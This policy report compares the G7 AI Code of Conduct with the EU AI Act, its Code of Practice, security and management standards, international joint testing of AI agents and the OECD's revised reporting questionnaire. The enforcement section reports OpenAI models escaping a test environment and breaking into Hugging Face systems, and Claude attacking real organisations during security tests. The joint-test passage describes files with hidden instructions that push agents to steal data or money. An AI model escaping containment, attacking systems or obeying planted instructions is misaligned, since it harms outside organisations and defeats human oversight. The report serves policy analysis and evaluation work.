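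The special tier for systemic risk emerged that autumn, so the G7 talks could have affected it. But a note from the Council of the EU (2023) describes the compromise as a merger of the two institutions' positions, adjusted after feedback from national delegations. The White House pledges could also explain much of the resemblance, since the G7 borrowed from them.

The final law refers to work abroad only in general terms. Under Article 56, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, the EU's own codes of practice should take into account "international approaches". Neither that article nor the recital explaining it mentions the G7.

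The European Commission was similarly cautious in 2023. It described the G7 Code as a complement to the Act, which leaves open whether either came from the other. In the Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), President Ursula von der Leyen described the G7 texts as "reflecting EU values" and urged developers to sign the Code as soon as possible.

### France, Germany and Italy

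The clearest link between the Process and the Act is a failed proposal by the EU's three G7 countries. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wrote a joint paper opposing detailed legal rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology. They suggested that these codes could follow the principles the G7 had defined in the Process. Developers would have published information about their models and would at first have faced no sanctions for breaking a code.

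France and Germany were home to two of Europe's most promising model developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and all three governments worried that strict rules would hold European companies back. If they had won, something like the G7 Code would have replaced the Act's rules on models. But the Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed, as Agence Europe reported after the December negotiations. The three governments still got part of what they wanted, because legislators kept the duties short and left the details to a code of practice.

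Since then, none of the three has turned the G7 Code into national law. Italy passed an AI law in September 2025. It covers matters such as harmful deepfakes and the use of AI in medicine and the courts, but under Article 3 it creates no duties for general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. France set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security in early 2025. The institute brings together existing bodies, including LNE, the testing laboratory that advised the OECD on its questionnaire. It could help with the independent testing in Action 1, but it has no power to regulate developers.

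### The Code of Practice

Like the G7 Code of Conduct, the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it explains how to comply with a law that applies to companies whether or not they sign the code.

EU product-safety laws usually rely on detailed technical standards for this purpose. Caroli explains that legislators chose a code instead because standards would have taken too long to write and few companies had experience managing the risks of very capable models. The code is meant to serve until standards are ready.

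Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Model providers made up only about 4 percent of participants in the first plenary meeting, but they also had separate workshops with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. Caroli expected the workshops to matter more than the plenaries. The process was still far more open than the G7's negotiations in 2023. The experts missed their deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the code on 10 July.

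The Code of Practice has three chapters:

- **Transparency** contains a standard form for documenting a model.
- **Copyright** covers the provider's copyright policy, including how it collects material from the web.
- **Safety and Security** is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

The first two chapters of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third overlaps most with the G7 Code. Its signatories commit to writing a safety framework that defines levels of risk, which are a form of capability threshold, and explains which levels they will accept. They also commit to giving the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it.

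### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

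Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed all three chapters but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The objection is more serious than it would be against the G7 Code, because a regulator will use the Code of Practice when it judges whether a company has obeyed the law.

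Meta neither signed the Code of Practice nor filed a report under the first version of the OECD's framework. Mistral AI and xAI didn't file reports either, but both signed at least part of the code, most likely because signing helps a company deal with a legal duty it already has, while a report to the OECD brings mainly publicity.

### What a company gains by signing

Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission says will reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. They can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

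A company that does not sign still has all its duties under the Act. According to Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that has models with systemic risk must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta therefore has to explain its own methods to the Commission.

Signing the Code of Practice does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes the legal effect of codes of practice as limited in its recitals. The recitals also deny codes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company that follows an approved standard has met the legal requirement. In 2024 Caroli had expected the Code to have much the same effect as that presumption. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the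 Code by a formal legal act. The Commission now has to publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

### Three subjects compared

| Subject | G7 Code | AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers should test for risks, considering seven kinds | Providers must evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | Signatories assess at least four named risks and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before release |
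| Incident reporting | Developers should share information and report incidents, with no deadline | Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" | First report within 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Model weights | Secure storage, limited access and detection of insider threats | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Signatories state which attackers they are defending against, encrypt weights, control access and have outsiders review their security |

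The incident deadlines run from when the company learns its model was involved. Signatories commit to following the first report with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to sending a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The EU's risk assessment requirements are stricter than the G7's but cover a narrower range of risks. Signatories must assess four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks, but ordinary bias and privacy breaches, which Action 1 includes, may not be large enough to count as systemic. Other EU laws cover some of these.

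The Code of Practice would also settle most of the argument about the hypothetical company that released a powerful model after only internal tests. Signatories commit to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for evaluators and found none. The company could no longer just say that its own staff were enough if it had signed the Code. Otherwise, it would have to convince the Commission that its internal tests met the Act's requirements.

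Signatories send their model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under Action 3 of the G7 Code, the report itself should be public. If Google released another model without a public safety report, it could satisfy the AI Office with a confidential one and still face the kind of criticism it drew over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Delays and changes to the Act

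The July 2026 amendment kept the duties for general-purpose models but postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time.

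Providers whose generative systems were already on the market got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. This marking requirement is the legal counterpart of Action 7 in the G7 texts, and it applies to many companies besides the leading developers.

The EU also weakened its duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff learn, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The duty is still legally binding, but it is now closer to the undemanding twelfth Guiding Principle.

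Although the amendment loosened some rules, it also banned systems designed to create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. It gave the AI Office more power over products that companies build on their own models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand evaluations of a model and restrict its access to the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

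Within weeks, the Commission used its new powers to send information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 26 August 2026). The requests were its first regulatory step under the Act's rules on models and followed several hacking incidents involving AI models.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which Claude attacked real organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), a testing partner had mistakenly given Claude internet access during what was supposed to be a simulation.

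In October the AI Office sent both companies questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, and it received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission had not fined either company.

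The case could depend on whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

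The official's reading has some support in the text. Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as selling it, and the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. But the testers had meant to use closed environments, so a court might not see the incidents as real-world tests. The companies could also point out that at least some of the incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines.

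The G7 Code would be simpler to apply. Under Action 1, developers should test in secure environments, and both companies' environments were evidently not secure enough. However, no G7 body could demand an explanation, and the companies could argue that by disclosing the incidents they had shared information about them "as appropriate".

### Whether the G7 Code is redundant in Europe

There is a good case that the G7 Code now adds little for a large developer that sells its models in the EU. The Act covers testing, incidents and security, and the Code of Practice explains in far more detail what to do about them. Caroli predicted in 2024 that the EU's document would matter more than the other international efforts because more people had helped write it and it would have more legal force. The companies' reports to the OECD support this, since the companies emphasised EU law as an influence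 on how they govern AI.

The Code of Practice could replace the G7 Code as a model for other countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Safety and Security chapter may indicate which norms will shape global expectations of frontier developers. That chapter also gives clearer instructions than the G7 Code does.

Defenders of the G7 Code can point out that the EU's AI Act does not require model providers to invest in safety research or work on global challenges, and that its strictest duties cover only the most capable models. The G7 Code also calls for more public reporting. It applies in countries where the EU has no authority, which is what the Commission meant by a complement at international level. *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, raised the possibility that the Code could be a common element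 in different countries' rules.

Bommasani and colleagues think well-designed transparency reports could make compliance cheaper, because the requirements of different jurisdictions overlap. In the EU, this would work only if the AI Office accepted material from a G7 report as evidence, which the Act does not oblige it to do.

The G7 commitments seem more redundant on severe risks, where a company that meets the EU's requirements has already done most of what the G7 asks for. They may add more on openness, because a reader outside the AI Office may learn more from a good report to the OECD than from the summaries that EU rules require. But this depends on companies writing more specific reports than many did in 2025.

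## Technical standards and shared testing methods

Under Action 10 of the Code, the G7 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. Good standards could make the other actions much less vague. For example, two developers can both agree to keep model weights secure but take very different measures to do so. A standard defines terms and specifies controls (safeguards a company must have in place) precisely enough for an auditor to ask for proof.

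*AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, uses an imaginary car dealer to illustrate the problem. When a customer asks how fast and how safe a car is, the dealer says it is very fast and very safe but gives no figures. The dealer also offers certificates showing that the car meets all the regulations, but the customer still can't compare it with another car. Many of the company reports of 2025 also made claims without giving figures.

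### Standards for managing AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write joint standards through committees of national experts. Three of these are especially relevant to the Code:

- **ISO/IEC 42001** (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its work on AI. An annex lists 38 controls.
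- **ISO/IEC 23894** (2023) is guidance on managing AI risks. It adapts ISO's general standard on risk, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. These are usually the organisation's own objectives, so the emphasis differs from the Code's.
- **ISO/IEC 42005** (2025) is guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society, and on documenting the assessment.

Independent firms can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 because it sets requirements, while the other two give advice. ISO published 42001 less than two months after the G7 published the Code. The standard adds the most detail to Action 5 of the Code, on risk policies.

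The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map (understand the context and its risks), measure and manage. Companies use it voluntarily, and NIST does not certify them. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* lists this framework and all three ISO/IEC standards among those a company can report that it uses.

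In 2024 NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute published a mapping between the American framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. They compared the terms, then matched the contents. A company that has followed the Japanese guidelines can see which parts of the American framework it has probably covered already. This is a modest form of the interoperability that G7 ministers wanted in 2023. However, matching passages may not be equally strict, and the mapping predates Japan's 2025 and 2026 revisions.

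### From Action 6 to an auditor's request

Under Action 6, developers should keep model weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access". The Code does not specify how limited the access should be or how a developer could prove that it is limited.

ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, is more specific. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls in an annex. Control 8.3 requires an organisation to restrict access to information in line with its own access policy. Model weights are information, so the control can apply to them even though it was not written for AI.

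An auditor checking this control at an AI developer would probably ask for:

- the access policy, and the name of the person responsible for it;
- a list of every account that can read or copy the weights;
- for a sample of those accounts, a record of who approved the access, why, and when someone last reviewed it;
- logs showing who opened the files;
- a list of employees who have left, to check that the company closed their accounts.

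If the auditor finds that an engineer who resigned in March could still download the weights in June, the company has failed to follow its own policy and must correct the fault to keep its certificate. Action 6 alone would not support such a definite finding.

A company seeking certification writes its own access policy. If the policy lets 400 employees copy the model weights, and the list of people with access contains those 400 employees, the company may well pass. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer should check that the certificate covers the computers where the company trains and stores its models. The company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

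ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, has written security requirements for AI. It started from a voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025, turned it into a technical specification that year, and later issued it as European Standard EN 304 223. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to the end of its life. Developers have to consider attacks particular to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to change a model's behaviour. They also have to dispose of old models and data securely, which Action 6 does not mention.

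Neither standard specifies how strong the protection should be. Keeping out a careless employee is much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence service. The EU's Code of Practice deals with this better, because signatories have to state which attackers they are defending against.

### What a management certificate proves

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that an organisation has assessed its risks, made people responsible for them, kept records and corrected its mistakes. The organisation decides which risks it will accept, and the auditor does not have to test its models.

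The hypothetical company that released a powerful model after only internal tests could therefore hold a certificate. Its records might correctly show that staff found the malware problem, added a filter and got a manager's approval for the release, even if the filter works badly.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In 2026 it disclosed that Claude had attacked real organisations during security tests. This does not contradict the certificate, which was evidence that Anthropic had procedures for managing AI. Nobody had certified how Claude would behave in a badly configured test.

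Certificates still have some value. Bogen and colleagues found that companies' reports rarely explained who could stop a release. An auditor can do more than the OECD does with the reports, by insisting on an answer and returning a year later to check whether the company follows it.

### C2PA and the origin of content

For Action 7, the most developed specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works roughly like this:

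1. When an AI system makes an image, the software attaches a record of which tool made it and when.
2. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and includes it in the record.
3. The company signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and recomputes the hash. If either fails to match, someone has changed the image or the record.

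The record suits the Code well because it can identify the service that created the content without identifying the user. But the record is easy to lose. Screenshots do not carry it over, and some platforms remove it when users upload files. An image without a record may be a photograph or an AI image that has lost its record. A valid signature proves only who signed the record, so the picture may still be misleading.

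Detection software could help identify AI-generated content that carries no record of its origin. In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers planned further talks between national experts on detecting such content. They also mentioned a French open-source "Meta-detector", which combines the results of several detectors so that users can compare them. They did not adopt a common standard for marking or detection.

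### Late standards for the EU's AI Act

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, originally by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, published the first standard in July 2026.

Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, a tight timetable and the limited resources of the standards bodies. The committee is also one of the largest and most diverse in Europe, so consensus takes time. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international standards, so the experts could not simply adopt ISO's work.

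In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of the standards. National members would still comment on each draft in a public enquiry, but the committee could skip the final vote if the result was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the experts would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. A small group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

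Their objection was reasonable. Consensus gives a standard much of its authority, and a company that builds its procedures around the first version may have to change them after the experts review the comments. But companies also faced legal duties with no agreed way to meet them. CEN-CENELEC described the shortcut as exceptional and temporary.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. The Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal in October 2026, and a provider that follows it is now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The remaining planned standards cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

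Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of their work. The new standard includes a mapping between the Act's obligations and an existing 42001 system, according to the British standards body BSI's page *BS EN 18286:2026*. Companies still have to fill any gaps the mapping reveals.

EN 18286 does little to clarify the G7 Code for the developers the Code is aimed at. It is for high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such, and like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how an organisation works more than how a model performs.

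The openness of the standards process is also disputed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that consumer representatives helped write EN 18286 from the beginning. But on 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The request matters because expert committees write these standards, which can decide in practice what a law requires.

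### The network of AI institutes

Management standards don't specify how to test a model, and a network of government institutes has been working on testing methods. Ten members set up the network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement by Britain's DSIT. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. NIST says American participation is aimed at practices that "promote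 innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The American centre has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The Network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, and published a third, larger one in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members, not including the United States, tested AI agents. They wanted to learn how to test agents well, so they did not name the models or give any developer a pass or fail.

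### What the third joint test found

One part of the exercise, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group of tasks were innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password.

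The larger model handled about 46 percent of tasks safely on average, and the smaller one about 23 percent. The best result in any language was 57 percent. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, some pass rates reached about 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

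The pass rates also reflect both safety and ability. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and in one group of tasks it failed if it could not use the tools. In Farsi, lack of ability made the models look safer, because they often started harmful tasks but could not finish them. The Canadian team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

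The institutes then checked whether AI models could do the marking. The two judge models disagreed with human markers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. The judges classified one task as harmless even though it required an agent to move money out of stolen accounts. This is a problem for developers that have too many test results for people to read and so rely on automated marking.

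Britain led the other part, on cyberattack skills. The testers ran two openly available models on 119 hacking puzzles and varied the settings. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small units into which models divide text), produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output, although the report is inconsistent about which one.

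Faults in the test environment caused more trouble. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Errors like this can make a model look safer than it is, because a low score on a hacking test suggests that the model is less able to hack. A regulator comparing two companies' scores would need to know that both had checked for such faults.

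### Making risk assessments comparable

The Network finished its first guidance in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators who run automated tests of language models to decide in advance exactly what they are measuring, and always to score different models by the same criteria. It allows prompts to differ between models, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. It also recommends checking automated marking against human judgments, which is sensible after the joint test.

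If two laboratories followed this guidance, their results would be easier to compare. But it covers only a small part of what Action 1 involves. It does not cover red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps someone carry out a dangerous task. It also does not cover how to interpret the results. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the members will now work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

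How much to publish about testing is another unsettled question. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about test methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions can also make them less reliable, because developers may train models on the answers.

In their May 2026 declaration, the G7 ministers said they planned to start discussions, involving members of the Network and the OECD, to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". The mismatch between OpenAI's and NTT's risk levels showed why this is needed. An agreed way to translate between such scales would help customers and regulators, even if each company kept its own.

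The ministers promised only discussions, without committing to a common method or setting a deadline. They also wanted the work to promote innovation and the adoption of AI, so it may concentrate on reducing paperwork. France's presidency ends in December 2026, and whether the G7 continues the work after that will depend largely on the United States.

### Where there is still no agreed standard

Actions 8 and 9 concern research priorities and social goals, for which a technical standard would make little sense, and Action 10 is about standards themselves. The other eight have very uneven support:

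| Action | Closest standard or guidance | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005; the Network's guidance | How to red-team advanced models, and which results should stop a release |
| 2. Monitoring after release | ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111, on reporting and fixing software vulnerabilities | How to monitor misuse of a model |
| 3. Public reports | No common standard for advanced models | Required contents, figures and timing |
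| 4. Sharing information | No common standard for advanced models | What counts as an incident, and when to report it |
| 5. Risk policies | ISO/IEC 42001 | How much risk a policy may accept |
| 6. Security | ISO/IEC 27001; ETSI EN 304 223 | Which attackers a developer must be able to keep out |
| 7. AI-generated content | C2PA | Reliable marks for text, and marks that survive copying |
| 11. Data | ISO/IEC 27701, on managing privacy | Safeguards for copyright |

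The gaps in Actions 3 and 4 would be the easiest to fill, because a standard could copy the deadlines already in the EU's Code of Practice and California's law, but governments would have to agree. Copyright presents a similar problem. Experts can standardise a signal that websites use to refuse the use of their content, but only lawmakers and courts can decide when a developer has to obey it.

Action 1 is harder because the science is unfinished. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised President Trump they would work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that these evaluators have no uniform rules and depend on the companies they assess. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results often reveal little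 about how a model will behave elsewhere.

Better tests alone will not settle how much risk is acceptable. The American centre and the company Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found they usually answered even when they recognised a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Developers can now measure this in their own models, but there is no agreed score at which they should delay a release.

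## 2026: the revised reporting questionnaire

The OECD replaced its questionnaire after little more than a year of reports. It launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, at an event that Tech7 organised alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. Organisations from seven countries had tried out a draft, according to the OECD (2026).

The main aim of the revision was to get more reports, especially from small and medium-sized firms. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade publication Alliancy, called the first round's 25 reports a modest result for a project backed by the G7. The OECD also wanted to reach beyond the large model developers to companies that build products on their models or use them.

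### Roles, boxes and tools

An organisation starts by selecting one or more of three roles. A model developer designs and trains AI models. An application developer builds a product or service on a model, and a deployer puts such a product to use. A bank that buys a finished chatbot is a deployer, but if it builds the chatbot itself on a rented model, it is also an application developer.

Symbols beside each question show which roles it is for. The OECD recommends 30 of the 31 numbered questions for model developers, 30 for application developers and 22 for deployers. The two developer lists share 29 questions. Only model developers are asked about sources of training data, while application developers and deployers are asked about telling users that they are dealing with AI. Dividing the questions by role therefore saves deployers some work but does little for a small company that builds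 an app on somebody else's model, the kind of firm the OECD hoped to attract.

The new form has fewer numbered questions than version 1, which had 39, but it also has 43 lettered follow-ups. Most questions now begin with tick boxes or a yes-or-no answer, usually followed by an open field. Ticking boxes is quick, but the OECD's instructions for the pilot, *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, still gave the old estimate of three to four hours. In an optional field, organisations can estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance. If enough of them do, the OECD will have better evidence of the burden than its own estimate.

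Most questions also have a field for "tools used" and "metrics used". Organisations can name items from the OECD's online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, or propose new ones for it. This could, for example, help a small firm find out what similar firms use to test for bias. However, the field is only for names, so a developer can report that it uses a well-known safety benchmark without giving its score.

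A few of the boxes are odd. The list of safeguards for the lawful use of training data includes preparing data in a "transformative" way and training that makes "non-consumptive use" of the data. American developers use these arguments to defend copying without permission, so a company that ticks these boxes is describing its legal position rather than a safeguard. Another box in the same list, on respecting websites' machine-readable requests not to train on their content, is much more useful to rights holders.

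### Thresholds for severe risk

In question 1A, organisations explain how they define the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" unless they reduce it adequately. This fills a gap in version 1. A footnote refers to the capability thresholds in the Seoul commitments.

A threshold can also be based on how serious a harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether it could be reversed. Thresholds of this kind suit deployers better. A hospital can't easily measure whether a model it rents could help design a weapon, but it can decide how many wrong diagnoses it would tolerate before switching a system off.

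Organisations without formal thresholds can describe their policies or decision criteria instead. This is fair to small firms, but it also lets a leading developer avoid giving thresholds. The OECD still does not define "unreasonable", so an answer as incomplete as OpenAI's in 2025 would remain acceptable.

### Outside testing

Question 2 lists many ways to find risks before and after deployment. It has separate boxes for internal and independent third-party red-teaming, so readers can see whether a company claims to use outside testers. Organisations also state whether any national AI safety or security institute is involved.

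That is clearer, but the company can answer "yes" without naming the institute, the model or the date. A bare "yes" gives an outsider much less to check than OpenAI's 2025 answer, which named the institutes.

A tick also doesn't show whether the tests took place before release, after it or both. The hypothetical company that released a powerful model after only internal tests could hire outside testers a month later and truthfully tick the box for independent red-teaming.

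### Who may approve a release

The hypothetical company would have more trouble with question 2A, probably the best in the new form. Every organisation has to describe how it decides to deploy a model or system. The answer should cover:

- who has the authority to decide;
- what evidence and criteria they need, which may include independent external testing;
- any limits on how to interpret the test results;
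- who has to sign off;
- which safeguards, such as monitoring or a gradual release, must be in place first.

Bogen and colleagues had suggested asking about decision-making authority and how staff escalate high-risk cases. Question 2A directly covers decision-making authority. Question 21A separates advisory bodies from decision-making ones and has organisations identify who is finally accountable.

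If a company answers 2A precisely, outsiders can hold it to that answer. For example, if the company wrote that its safety committee must approve each release, and a journalist later found that the chief executive had overruled the committee, the report would be false or out of date, and the OECD would have grounds to remove the company from its list.

The question does not cover what happened in practice, so a company need not disclose whether its committee has ever delayed a product. It also need not say whether its safety team is independent of the people who profit from a product's release, another point Bogen and colleagues had raised.

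### Security

Version 1 had one question on information security, with five parts to be answered in a single open field. In the revised questionnaire, Question 11 has 31 boxes across four lists, followed by a compulsory description of the main measures. The lists cover policies and assessments, technical controls, the protection of valuable assets such as model weights, and insider threats.

The new lists are a useful reminder for small firms, which may not have thought about hidden instructions that trick an AI system or about vetting staff with sensitive access. Each list also has a box for responsibilities that the organisation has passed by contract to its model or infrastructure provider. Version 1 had no such option, so a company that rented everything from a cloud provider had to explain this in its own words or mark the question as not applicable.

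The boxes are easy for a leading developer to tick. A company can tick "limit access" no matter how many employees can copy its weights, and it does not have to state which attackers it expects to keep out. A box for reviewing security "regularly" has also replaced the version 1 question on how often the company did so.

Question 8 covers the security of test environments, and its checkboxes include isolated environments and restrictions on internet access. Within two months of the questionnaire's launch, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. A developer could tick both boxes in good faith and still have a similar incident, because the boxes record whether a control exists, not how well it works.

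### Controls for AI agents

The OECD has added AI agents to the questionnaire without waiting for the G7 to revise the Code. Question 14 establishes whether an organisation develops or deploys agents and which controls it applies:

- limits on what the agent can do, such as which tools and files it can use;
- human oversight, such as approval for sensitive actions or a way to interrupt the agent;
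- monitoring for unusual behaviour;
- logs of what the agent did.

There is also a box for "not currently implemented", which makes it easier for a company to be honest.

The categories are sensible. A rule that a person must approve every payment, for example, could stop the kind of theft that the AI institutes simulated in their joint test. But a company with that rule would tick the same box as one whose staff can only shut down the whole system after noticing a problem. Question 14 has no open field for explaining the difference, although organisations can describe their approach to agents in 1A and elsewhere.

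Agents appear in other questions too. In question 2, a company that assesses the risks of several agents interacting has to explain how it monitors them. Question 26 covers whether the company tells users that a system is acting on their behalf, for example by making purchases or sending messages.

### One small firm, two questionnaires

A hypothetical French company illustrates what the tick boxes change. It has 20 employees, rents a language model, and sells housing associations a chatbot that answers tenants' questions.

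Under the OECD's version 1, question 1b was an open question about the practices a company used to identify and evaluate risks. The firm might have written:

> Before each release, two engineers spend three days trying to make the chatbot give wrong advice or reveal another tenant's details. In March they found that it invented notice periods in about one in 20 answers, so it now has to quote the tenancy agreement. A consultant tested our login system but not the chatbot. We read tenants' complaints every Monday.

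Version 2.0 replaces this question with question 2. The firm would tick internal red-teaming, internal metrics and incident reports. It would leave independent red-teaming unticked, because the consultant did not test the chatbot, and answer "no" to whether an institute was involved.

Readers can quickly compare the firm with every other application developer by looking at the same boxes, in any language. The firm's lack of outside testing is also harder to hide. In version 1, the firm could have left out the sentence about the consultant, and few readers would have noticed.

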